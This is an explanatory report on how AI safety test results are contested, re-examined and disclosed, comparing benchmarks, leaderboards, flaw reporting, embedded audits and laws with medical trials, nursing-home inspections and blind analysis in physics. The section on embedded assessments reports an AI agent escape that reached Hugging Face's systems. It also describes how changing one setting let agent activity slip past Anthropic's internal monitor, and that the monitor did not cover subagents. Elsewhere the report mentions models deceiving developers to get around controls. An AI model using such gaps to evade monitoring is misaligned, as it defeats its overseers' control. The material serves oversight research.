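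MLCommons has its own conflicts of interest to manage. Before publishing the jailbreak results, it circulated preliminary figures to members of its working group and to outside experts. Employees of AI developers sit in that group, and the paper's many contributors include people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Two of the eight tested models were Google's. None of this shows that anyone influenced a grade, and people who build models may be good at spotting mistakes in a test. But having staff in the group gave a company access to draft results that companies outside it lacked.

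To answer such doubts, MLCommons keeps the prompts, responses, human labels and scoring records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far this access has included a member organisation's review of the attack software. MLCommons publishes the scoring rules and the grader's error rates but withholds the underlying evidence, because publishing the prompts would help attackers and let developers train on them.

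The paper also raises doubts about some favorable results that no developer would have contested. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain prompts. The models may have resisted the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or the grader may have failed to decode their answers. Maple and colleagues say that the results don't show which explanation is correct and need further investigation.

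Benchmark operators don't have to consult developers or give them a right of reply. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark from Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, ranks eleven named systems, several of them sold by its competitors. Iterate did not notify or consult any of the companies before publication, or give them a chance to respond. It left its own products out of the ranking and disclosed all of this in the paper. Developers therefore had no chance to soften the results, but they also couldn't use their knowledge of the products to correct mistakes before publication. The employee responsible for the answer key works for Iterate, which competes with several of the companies ranked.

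### Chatbot Arena: choosing which score appears

Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by popularity, isn't a safety test, but it is the best-known example of developers choosing among results that an outsider produced. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Developers can't contest a vote, but for a long time they could enter several unreleased versions of a model under invented names, see how each one scored, and release the one they preferred without the other scores ever being published.

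*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, a developer that tested ten versions and chose the best score could expect that score to be roughly 100 points higher than if it had tested only one. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

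That gain depends on how much the versions differ. To show the effect of chance alone, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart. If a gap of that size is typical, the best of ten identical copies would score about 23 points above their average, and the best of 27 about 30 points. The rest of the simulated gain comes from real differences between versions, so a developer that tests ten different versions and releases the best is partly selecting a better model, at least by the voters' standard.

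The Arena's operator, then called LMArena, said the simulation was unrealistic. It also said that any developer could test unreleased models, and that one company's decision to submit more of them did not make the system unfair to another. The objection to the simulation has some merit, and new votes after release will also correct a score that was high by luck. The fairness argument is weaker, because a small laboratory may not have 27 versions to test, and readers of the ranking had no way to know how many versions each developer had tested.

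Several of the researchers had a stake in the dispute because they worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete in the Arena. Some of their other findings don't depend on the simulation, including an estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 openly downloadable models together had received about 30%. Developers can use such data to tune a model to what the voters like.

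A few weeks before the study appeared, Meta had announced Llama 4 with an Arena score that put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. The operator said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as the operator expected. It published more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and revised its rules. When the released version entered the ranking, it placed around thirtieth. The votes for the experimental version were valid, but their score was attached to a different model, an error that checking individual verdicts would not have found.

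For a safety benchmark, the equivalent would be testing many versions in private and publishing the lowest failure rate. MLCommons treats every changed configuration as a separate system, so a developer can't claim one version's grade for another, but readers still don't learn how many versions the developer tried first.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index: a contest that changes the facts

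The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published the first edition in 2023. Before publication, they sent each of the ten companies its draft scores and let it contest them. Most did, and the average score moved only slightly, to 37 out of 100.

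A company has no reason to contest a point it received but did not deserve, so this re-examination was one-sided too. The harm is limited because the researchers make the final decision and the evidence is public. A company earns a point for transparency only if outsiders can read what it disclosed, so a rival or a journalist can check whether the researchers awarded it correctly.

For the second edition, published in May 2024, the researchers asked developers to submit reports about their own practices, scored the reports and discussed disagreements with the developers. The average score rose to 58 among 14 developers. Much of the rise came from information that developers first disclosed during this process, covering an average of 16.6 questions each. Without those disclosures, the average score would have been about 41.

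When a company responds to a zero on the Index by publishing the missing information, the public knows more, so the higher score is accurate. The closest equivalent in a safety test is a patch that works. But the Index measures how companies behave when they know that someone is about to score them, and they may behave differently in other years.

The 2025 edition changed the questions, adding some about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average fell 18 points to 40, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14. The researchers concluded that transparency had declined, but harder questions and new companies must account for part of the fall, so it isn't a clean measure of how much the same companies changed.

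### Flaw reports and who judges them

Benchmark operators decide in advance what to test, whereas outsiders in a flaw-reporting programme look for problems nobody listed and have to convince somebody that what they found is a flaw. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise in August 2024 in which 495 people at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to find flaws in OLMo, an openly available language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

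Each report went to a panel from OLMo's own safety programme, which decided whether it showed that the institute needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, abilities or potential harms. If so, the institute changed the model's documentation and paid the reporter. Reporters therefore had to show that the documentation gave readers the wrong idea of the model. A single bad answer was weak evidence of this, since every language model gives some.

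This standard can lead to disputes. Suppose a reporter shows the model giving dangerous medical advice in 5% of conversations about drug doses. If the documentation says not to use the model for medical questions, the panel can reply that the documentation already covers the problem, and the reporter can answer that users will ask anyway. Both accept the 5% figure but disagree about what the model is supposed to do. The vendor has an advantage because it wrote the documentation, and it could defeat many future reports by adding broad warnings.

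At DEF CON the vendor also judged the reports. It had agreed in advance to pay for good ones, which is more than reporters usually get, but the people deciding whether the model's documentation was inadequate came from the programme responsible for it. An independent panel would remove that conflict of interest, though it would know less about the model.

In 2025, Longpre, Klyman, McGregor and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI developers adopt a common system for reporting flaws, modelled on the one security researchers use for software bugs. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), outsiders who found a flaw at the time could email the developer, which might never answer, or post about it on social media. Neither route ensured a fix.

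The proposal has three parts. First, reporters would fill in a standard form with enough information for the developer to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. The form would also record whether the flaw had caused harm and whether anyone was exploiting it. Second, developers would promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts. Third, a public clearinghouse, the Disclosure Coordination Center, would track known flaws and what developers had done about them. Flaws often carry over between models with similar training data or designs, so one report could warn several companies.

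The clearinghouse matters most for the published record. A developer that rejects a report by email leaves no public record, but an entry in a public register would show both the report and the response. The register would also include unsafe outputs that the developer's own graders had passed, which the developer has the least reason to look for. It couldn't give a failure rate, because nobody would know how many conversations the reporters tried before they found each flaw. The number of entries would also depend on how many people were looking, so a popular model could appear worse than an obscure one. At the time of the proposal, the researchers were building a prototype website and discussing a pilot with possible partners.

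### Assessors inside the company

An outside tester who only sends prompts to a model can judge its answers but not the systems around it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as the developer's own risk staff, usually in the developer's offices. The evaluators would test internal systems, interview staff and read documents such as incident logs.

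METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity look as if it did not come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so the monitor ignored it. The monitor also did not cover subagents, the helper agents that an agent starts. In both cases, the monitor raised no flag that anyone could re-examine. METR noted that some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to see without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

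In the second assessment, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked at OpenAI to investigate the escape that reached Hugging Face's systems. They had planned two days on site, but the work took six after OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of the report. The drafts led the evaluators to collect more evidence, which is a better use of a review period than negotiating over wording. But the evaluators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

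Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer should see an evaluator's findings before publication and have a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions. They cite limits proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected its conclusions, and the report could include unresolved disagreements.

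A right to correct errors is one-sided in practice, because a developer will point out a weakness the evaluator overstated but has little reason to mention one the evaluator missed. Charnock and colleagues partly address this by giving evaluators several sources to compare. Staff may describe problems that formal documents leave out, although they may also censor themselves when an evaluator is present.

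An optional exit clause would affect the record much more, because it would let the developer block publication of the findings. The evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Suppose that evaluators complete 20 assessments, six of them with seriously adverse findings, and developers block four of those six. Readers would see 16 reports, two of them adverse, which is 12.5% instead of the true 30%. Because the dates are public, readers would also know that four reports were missing and could work out that the true share was between 10% and 30%. Like MLCommons' list of absent models, the disclosure limits how far a developer can mislead readers by withholding a result. Charnock and colleagues accept that the clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but warn that it lets them keep adverse findings from the public.

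Even without an exit clause, a developer that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous evaluator presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a published response from the developer. Where that isn't yet possible, they would accept regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body.

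Continuous access may make evaluators reluctant to criticise people they have worked beside for years. The paper suggests rotating staff, or having colleagues who don't work at the company review the findings. Evaluators could also be required to wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed.

Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised them the kind of access an employee has. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. METR had less freedom to publish when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had a right to review the report.

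### Who sets the terms

The evaluators' independence depends on an agreement that the developer can decline to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days with a model before its release. By comparison, MLCommons gives developers 14 days just to prepare for the publication of a test it runs.

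A short deadline limited what the public could learn from SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio had already reduced the scope to fit the five business days that OpenAI agreed to, and it received one day fewer. Some tests never ran, so the record has no results from them to dispute, though SecureBio didn't have to withdraw or soften any finding. Readers know about the cut because AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

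METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with developers because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying the full computing cost. It says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their staff and chooses its own methods.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm that also promotes Anthropic's products to large companies under a business arrangement. NPR reported that neither company addressed the potential conflict in its press release. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators should at least avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. Whether Accenture meets that condition depends on how much the promotion arrangement is worth to it.

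Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also propose a separate body to check the auditors. Readers of a single report can't tell whether the company approached other firms first. This resembles the problem with the Arena's private tests, except that the developer is choosing among evaluators instead of models.

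The table compares the arrangements described so far.

| Setting | Who may contest, and when | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | The developer, after a private practice test or by writing in after the official one | MLCommons | Grades, and the names of systems that opted out |
| *IBIB* | No developer before publication | Iterate.ai | Scores of eleven named systems |
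| Chatbot Arena in early 2025 | Nobody could contest votes, but a developer could drop private versions before release | Voters gave the score, and the developer chose the version | The score of the version the developer chose |
| Transparency Index | The company, before publication | The researchers | Scores for each company |
| OLMo at DEF CON | The reporter, by arguing that the documentation was inadequate | A panel from the vendor | Changes to the documentation, and a paper on the exercise |
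| Embedded assessment, as proposed | The developer, on facts and sensitive details before publication | The evaluator, unless the contract has an exit clause | A report that says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

### What laws and commitments require

The law could give evaluators some of the bargaining power they lack. As of December 2026, the main rules require developers to report on their testing, and some require outside scrutiny, but none appears to require developers to publish how many flagged failures they overturned.

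The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring checkable evidence. Developers can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of those models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more samples. Because the samples are random, they can include passes as well as failures.

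Five samples are far too few to find grading errors. If a grader flags 2% of outputs, five random samples have about a 90% chance of containing no flags at all. If 1% of the passes are really unsafe, five random passes have only about a 5% chance of including at least one unsafe output. A sample of 300 passes would have about a 95% chance, so the office's power to request more samples matters much more than the minimum. The public would not see the samples, since the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to manage the risk.

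Under an appendix to the Code, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code exempts a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and a developer that searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. NPR reported in September 2026 that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them and that no law mandated third-party evaluations. Both accounts can be right, because the Code's requirement binds only companies that signed it, which Meta refused to do.

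California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which third parties took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that corrected real grading errors and published only the adjusted failure rate could probably rely on that exception, even if it had never checked the results graded as passes.

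SB 53 also makes developers report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A flagged failure in such a test therefore doesn't trigger a report, whatever the developer does with the flag. The exclusion is reasonable, because companies would otherwise have a reason to run fewer tests. It leaves developers to describe in their own publications how they treated most flagged failures.

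New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny. According to Charnock and colleagues, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, which includes publishing a safety framework. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. If the framework doesn't cover rereading flagged failures, a company could overturn them selectively and still pass the audit.

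The newest commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document pledging to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. On December 3, the White House said the six companies would form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

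Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards those auditors might apply are final. The standards could still include a rule on how developers must report the results they re-examine.

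## What happened in medicine, care-home inspection and physics

Most rules on re-examining AI test results have yet to be written, but doctors, inspectors and physicists have argued for decades about who may reopen an unwelcome result. Four of their cases are useful because outside evidence, such as a better test or an independent reading of the same files, shows at least roughly whether the recheck improved the record.

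### Laboratory tests rechecked only where they disagree

Laboratories often evaluate a new diagnostic test by running it alongside an established one on a few hundred patients. When the two disagree, the established test may be wrong. This was a problem in the 1990s with chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Laboratories had relied on growing the bacterium in a culture, which misses some infections. New tests that amplified the bacterium's genetic material could detect infections that culture missed, but a laboratory that treated culture as the truth would count those results as false positives.

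Many researchers dealt with this through discrepant analysis. They ran a third test only on the samples where the first two disagreed, corrected the established test's result wherever the third contradicted it, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. A disagreement corresponds to a flagged failure in AI safety testing and an agreement to a pass, so the re-examination was one-sided.

In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), Hadgu showed that the method overstates the new test's accuracy even if the third test is perfect. The epidemiologist William Miller made a similar criticism in a 1998 paper subtitled "when two wrongs don't make a right". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests in the United States, worked through an example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

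In the example, 51 of 220 patients have the condition and the new test detects 44 of them. Its true sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects, is 86.3%. A laboratory that doesn't know who is ill compares the new test with an imperfect older one. The two agree on 211 patients and disagree on 9, and a perfect third test confirms the new test's result on 8 of the 9. After the laboratory corrects the older test's results for those 8 patients, the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8%.

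Every correction was right. The remaining errors are among the 211 agreements, where both tests missed six ill patients and wrongly called one healthy patient ill. Before the corrections, the new test seemed to detect 40 of 44 cases (90.9%), which was already too high, and the corrections raised the figure further. Re-examining only the flagged failures likewise moves a safety failure rate further from the truth when the grader raises few false flags and misses more real failures.

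Even an inaccurate third test would raise the apparent agreement. The FDA points out that flipping a coin to settle the disagreements would do the same, because a recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. In the example, a coin would settle about half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour and raise the agreement between the two tests from 95.9% to about 98%.

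The nonbinding guidance advises manufacturers not to use figures revised in this way. It says they can report the third test's results separately but should leave the original comparison unchanged. To estimate accuracy properly, they need to use the best available method as the third test and apply it to at least some of the patients on whom the first two tests agreed. In the FDA's example, a random sample of 50 of the 171 patients whom both tests called healthy would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the six missed cases.

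Hadgu's *Discrepant analysis* (1999) adds the objection of principle that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease. In discrepant analysis it does, because its results help determine which patients get a third test.

Green, Black and Johnson defended discrepant analysis in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998), which compared it with treating culture results as correct. For chlamydia tests, they found that discrepant analysis gave only a small bias in specificity, the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative, and that treating culture as correct was generally worse. The estimate of sensitivity was less reliable because it depended heavily on whether culture ever gave false positives.

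Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) concluded in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates of a test's accuracy, but that the result can be closer to or further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. In their invented data on 3,000 patients, the new test has an apparent sensitivity of 90% and a true sensitivity of about 95.6%. Correctly settling every disagreement between the new test and the reference test would give 98.6%, which is too high but closer to the true figure than 90% is.

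Hawkins and colleagues, two of whom worked for the test manufacturer Becton Dickinson, preferred to sample patients whose two test results agreed as well as those whose results differed. In their example, they applied the perfect test to 200 patients from each of the four combinations of results, which took 800 tests. Using the perfect test as the only comparison would have taken about 1,450 tests for the same precision, although the saving depends on the numbers used.

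The practice continued after the criticism. Long after 2007, *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* evaluated a chlamydia and gonorrhoea test in Chinese hospitals and used DNA sequencing to resolve disagreements between that test and a rival. It reported a sensitivity of 100.0% for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution". The sequencing confirmed the new test's result in only 3 of the 11 disputed urine samples. However, resolving the disagreements couldn't reveal infections that both tests had missed.

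### Two second readings of heart attacks

Large drug trials often have a central committee that re-examines deaths and suspected heart attacks and strokes, because doctors at hundreds of hospitals won't all apply a definition the same way. Its members normally don't know which drug a patient took. Two trials show how much the results of a second review can vary.

The PLATO trial, published in 2009, compared the anti-clotting drug ticagrelor with an older drug, clopidogrel, in more than 18,000 patients in 43 countries. AstraZeneca, which makes ticagrelor, sponsored it. *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication* (Mahaffey, Held and colleagues, 2014) compared the hospitals' count of heart attacks with the adjudication committee's. The hospitals reported 580 on ticagrelor and 618 on clopidogrel, a difference of 38. The committee counted 610 and 689, a difference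 of 79.

This changed whether the result was statistically significant. On the hospitals' count, the rate of heart attacks on ticagrelor was 0.88 times the rate on clopidogrel, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 1.00, and the difference was not significant. On the committee's count, the ratio was 0.84 and the difference was significant. The two ratios are close, but regulators and doctors take statistical significance seriously.

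The committee reviewed all the suspected heart attacks that hospitals reported, as well as cases that hospitals had not reported but that blood tests suggested. It could therefore find missed events as well as reject doubtful ones, and its total was 101 higher than the hospitals'.

Of those 101 extra heart attacks, 71 were in the clopidogrel group. If the committee had only added events, and hospitals had been equally likely to miss them in either group, chance would produce a split that uneven in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. But 101 is a net figure. The committee may have removed several hundred reported heart attacks and added several hundred others, which would make the same split much more likely to occur by chance. Ticagrelor may also have been particularly good at preventing the heart attacks that hospitals tended to miss.

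Critics suspected that the problem arose before the committee saw the files. In a 2013 paper, DiNicolantonio and Tomek alleged that the trial had inactivated, deleted, downgraded or failed to review events in patients taking ticagrelor. The trial's leaders, including Mahaffey, replied that the accumulated documents supported ticagrelor's superiority (Wallentin, Becker and colleagues, 2014). The Department of Justice also investigated the trial and closed its inquiry in 2014 without taking action.

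The dispute continued for another decade. In December 2024 The BMJ, a medical journal, reported that the FDA had approved ticagrelor in 2011 over the emphatic objections of its scientific reviewers. According to BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial*, more of the trial's American patients had died on ticagrelor than on clopidogrel, and AstraZeneca's first application had failed. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer who reviewed the second application, called it "the worst in my experience" for completeness.

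In 2025, *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results* used a dataset released by the FDA and concluded that the central review had been delayed and had inflated ticagrelor's benefit. The Hospitalist reported that AstraZeneca told The BMJ it had nothing to add to its 2014 statement. No outside group appears to have reread the full patient files, so it is still unclear whether the committee's count or the hospitals' was more accurate.

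An outside group did reread the files from RECORD, a trial GlaxoSmithKline sponsored to compare its diabetes drug rosiglitazone with older treatments in 4,447 patients. RECORD reported in 2009 that the drug had not increased cardiovascular deaths or hospital admissions overall. Doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug. Marciniak examined the trial before he turned to PLATO, and argued that cases had been mishandled in rosiglitazone's favour. In 2010 the FDA restricted the drug's use and required an independent rereading of the files.

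Reviewers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute did the rereading without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Mahaffey, who led the 2013 paper reporting the results, had been an investigator on PLATO, but this was somebody else's trial. For cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke combined, the original hazard ratio for rosiglitazone compared with the older treatments was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.15). The Duke reviewers got 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17). The ratios for heart attacks alone and for deaths from any cause also barely changed. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug that November.

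This agreement shows that the original committee read the files much as a careful outsider would, but not that the files were complete. The doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have affected which symptoms they recorded and sent for review, and a second reading can't recover a heart attack that nobody wrote down. The trial was also too small to settle the original worry. For heart attacks alone, the Duke reviewers' interval ran from 0.80 to 1.59, so the data were consistent with anything from a modest benefit to a large increase in risk.

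### Nursing-home citations that the public could not see

In the US, state inspectors cite nursing homes for failures in care, the most serious of which involve actual harm or immediate danger to residents. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) publishes the inspection results and a rating of one to five stars for each home on its Care Compare website, which families use to choose a home.

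A care home can dispute a citation. In December 2021, The New York Times reported that at least 2,700 dangerous incidents had not counted towards the ratings. State inspectors had found many of these incidents and their supervisors had confirmed the findings, but the citations then disappeared during an appeals process that the newspaper described as secretive. Other incidents were missing from the ratings because of what regulators called a technical glitch.

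That total counts incidents missing from the ratings, not appeals that were wrongly decided. Some of the homes that won presumably deserved to. To find out how many, reviewers with no stake in the outcome would have to examine a random sample of the disputed citations.

CMS did not show a citation until any dispute over it ended, which usually took about 60 days and sometimes longer. This delay could mislead families even when the home lost the dispute. If two homes received the same serious citation on the same day and only one disputed it, a family comparing them the next month would see the citation only for the home that had not disputed it.

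In January 2023, CMS began to display disputed citations on Care Compare. It said that few citations were under dispute at any time but that they could include very serious ones. It still leaves them out of the star rating until the dispute ends, so a family that looks only at the stars won't learn of them before then.

Other evidence suggests that inspectors missed many failures, which homes had no reason to dispute. Federal inspectors sometimes re-inspect a home soon after the state has, to check the state's work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2008 that in about 15% of these repeat inspections the state had failed to cite at least one deficiency at the most serious levels. Because appeals remove some false citations without adding any missing ones, even a perfectly fair appeals process would make homes look safer on average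 than the inspections had found them.

### Checking the work before seeing the answer

Physicists can use blind analysis to avoid rechecking only the results they dislike. A team hides its answer from itself while it looks for errors and settles its method. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* in 2015 that other fields should adopt the practice.

Their reason was that researchers tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them and stop looking when it seems right. Mistakes that push a result towards the expected value are therefore more likely to survive, even if everyone is honest. The experiment with World Bank job applicants found weak evidence of the same habit.

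One common way of hiding the answer is to add a secret number to it. Suppose earlier experiments measured a quantity as 10.0, and a program adds a hidden 2.7 to whatever the new team measures. The team sees 13.1. It can still compare the first half of its data with the second, because the program shifts both by the same amount. If it fixes a faulty detector and the figure drops to 12.6, it can't tell whether the fix moved the result closer to 10.0. When everyone agrees that the checks are finished, the team removes the 2.7 and publishes 9.9.

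The idea dates back at least to the 1930s, when Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked the machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees but not to tell him its exact size. He measured it only after finishing everything else, so he couldn't calculate his answer until then.

Blind analysis prevents a team from choosing what to recheck based on whether it likes the answer. It doesn't require rechecking every result the same number of times. Its drawback is that a bizarre final answer is sometimes the best clue to a mistake, and a blinded team sees that answer late. The team can still fix the mistake, but readers then need to know that it did so after seeing the result.

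The evidence that blinding makes physics more accurate is mostly indirect. Richard Feynman told a story about Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was about 0.6% too low. According to Feynman, later physicists who got a much higher value looked for reasons they might be wrong, while those who got a value close to Millikan's didn't look so hard, so the published figure rose slowly. This is one-sided re-examination in a case where the right answer is now known. But the story is an anecdote, with no record of who rechecked what, and nobody appears to have randomly assigned physics teams to work blind or unblinded and compared their errors.

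### What separates the four cases

The table shows who controlled each recheck and what readers saw during it. PLATO and RECORD have separate rows because their second readings had very different results.

| Case | Who chose what to recheck | Who judged | What readers saw meanwhile | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrepant analysis | The rule, which covered only disagreements | A third test, sometimes a very good one | Often only the revised accuracy | Always raised the new test's score, sometimes past the truth |
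| PLATO | The trial's procedures, for reported events and blood-test signals | A committee within the trial | Nothing until the trial ended | Widened the gap in the sponsor's favour, and nobody has settled whether correctly |
| RECORD, second reading | An outside institute, at the FDA's demand | The outside institute | The original result, with restrictions on the drug | Almost none |
| Nursing homes before 2023 | The home that received the citation | State and federal appeal officials | No citation | Hid serious findings, including some that officials later upheld |
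| Blind analysis | The research team, without knowing the answer | The research team | Nothing until the checks ended | Should remove the preference for expected answers, but nobody has measured by how much |

The choice of which cases to re-examine seems to matter most. In discrepant analysis, even a perfect third test could not remove the bias, because the samples that would have lowered the score were never sent for that test. Likewise, even an honest appeals panel never sees the failures that inspectors missed.

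Independent judges mainly make a result easier to trust. The Duke reviewers could have found a large change in the RECORD trial's results. They did not, and this was informative partly because they had not run the trial. PLATO's committee may have done equally good work, but the people who later vouched for it had run the trial. Physicists have shown that a team can sometimes check its own work fairly without outside judges, if it doesn't know which way each correction moves the answer.

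What readers see while a result is being re-examined matters even when the final decision is correct. In the nursing-home case, the disputing home benefited from the delay itself. The delay had the opposite effect in RECORD, because the FDA kept its restrictions in place during the rereading. That protected patients if the doubts were right, but it also limited access to a drug whose result the rereading largely upheld.

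RECORD and PLATO are two trials of different drugs, picked here because people disputed them, so they don't prove that outside rereading usually confirms the original result, or that rereading inside a trial usually favours the sponsor.

### How AI testing differs

AI testing has some advantages over all of these fields. A laboratory may have no sample left to retest, and RECORD's reviewers had only what the doctors had written down. An AI developer can save every prompt and answer, so a second reader can check them all, including the ones that passed. Rerunning a test also costs little compared with recruiting 18,000 patients. These advantages make a thorough check easier, but low-cost reruns also make it easier to repeat a failed test until it passes.

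The standard of truth is weaker for AI safety failures than for chlamydia. A patient either was or wasn't infected, even if no test was perfect, but whether an answer is harmful enough to count as unsafe is a judgement. Heart attacks are somewhere in between, since doctors need a definition to count them, and people argued for a long time about the count in PLATO. A safety team also needs to read individual answers to judge them, so it can't hide the outcome from itself as easily as a physicist can by adding 2.7 to a number.

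A developer may also have patched its model by the time of the second verdict. Ticagrelor was the same drug at the end of PLATO as at the start, so a second reading of the files could still provide evidence about the drug on sale. A nursing home can similarly fix a failing that an inspector cited, but the citation still describes what happened on the day of the visit.

The FDA could require a re-examination of the RECORD trial, and journalists obtained records from the PLATO trial through a freedom of information request. Outsiders have no equivalent general right to an AI developer's transcripts. In nursing homes, a state inspector makes the first judgment, whereas an AI developer often makes it for its own model.

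Delay may also matter more for AI, because developers often replace their leading models within months, while nursing homes usually operate for years. If the published record omits a failure while a developer disputes it for 60 days, many users may have switched to the next model by the end of the dispute.

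## Appeal, audit and disclosure rules, tested against the arithmetic

Several kinds of rule could stop re-examination from making a model look safer than it is. They could require a developer to review a random sample of passes as well as flags, publish a record of every result it contests, treat its count of overturned flags as only a minimum, send contested flags to a blind reviewer, or test each patch on new prompts. Each rule addresses a different part of the bias, so a developer that follows only one can still publish a misleading rate.

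Most of the rules can be tested on the hard-jailbreak example, scaled to 10,000 outputs. The true failure rate (p) is 10%, and the grader misses 16.4% of unsafe outputs (m) and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones (f). The grader flags 4,247 outputs, of which 836 are unsafe, and passes 5,753, of which 164 are unsafe. The raw failure rate is 42.5%. A developer that overturned every false flag and re-examined no passes would publish a rate of 8.4%.

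### Reading a random sample of flags and passes

Suppose reviewers read 500 flags and 500 passes, chosen at random. On average they will find about 98 unsafe outputs among the flags and 14 among the passes. Scaling these counts up to the full groups gives about 832 unsafe outputs among all 4,247 flags and 161 among all 5,753 passes, for a total of 993, or 9.9% of all outputs. Over many such samples the estimate averages 10.0%, and 95% of the estimates fall within about 1.7 points of that average.

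Colin Begg and Robert Greenes set out the idea in 1983 for medical tests. Doctors usually order a biopsy when a screening test is abnormal and seldom when it is normal, so the patients who have biopsies are a distorted sample. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. The scan was abnormal for 100 patients, 75 of whom had a biopsy, and 50 of those had the disease. It was normal for the other 400, 40 of whom had a biopsy, and 5 of those had the disease. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Scaling up the biopsy results to all patients in each group gives about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

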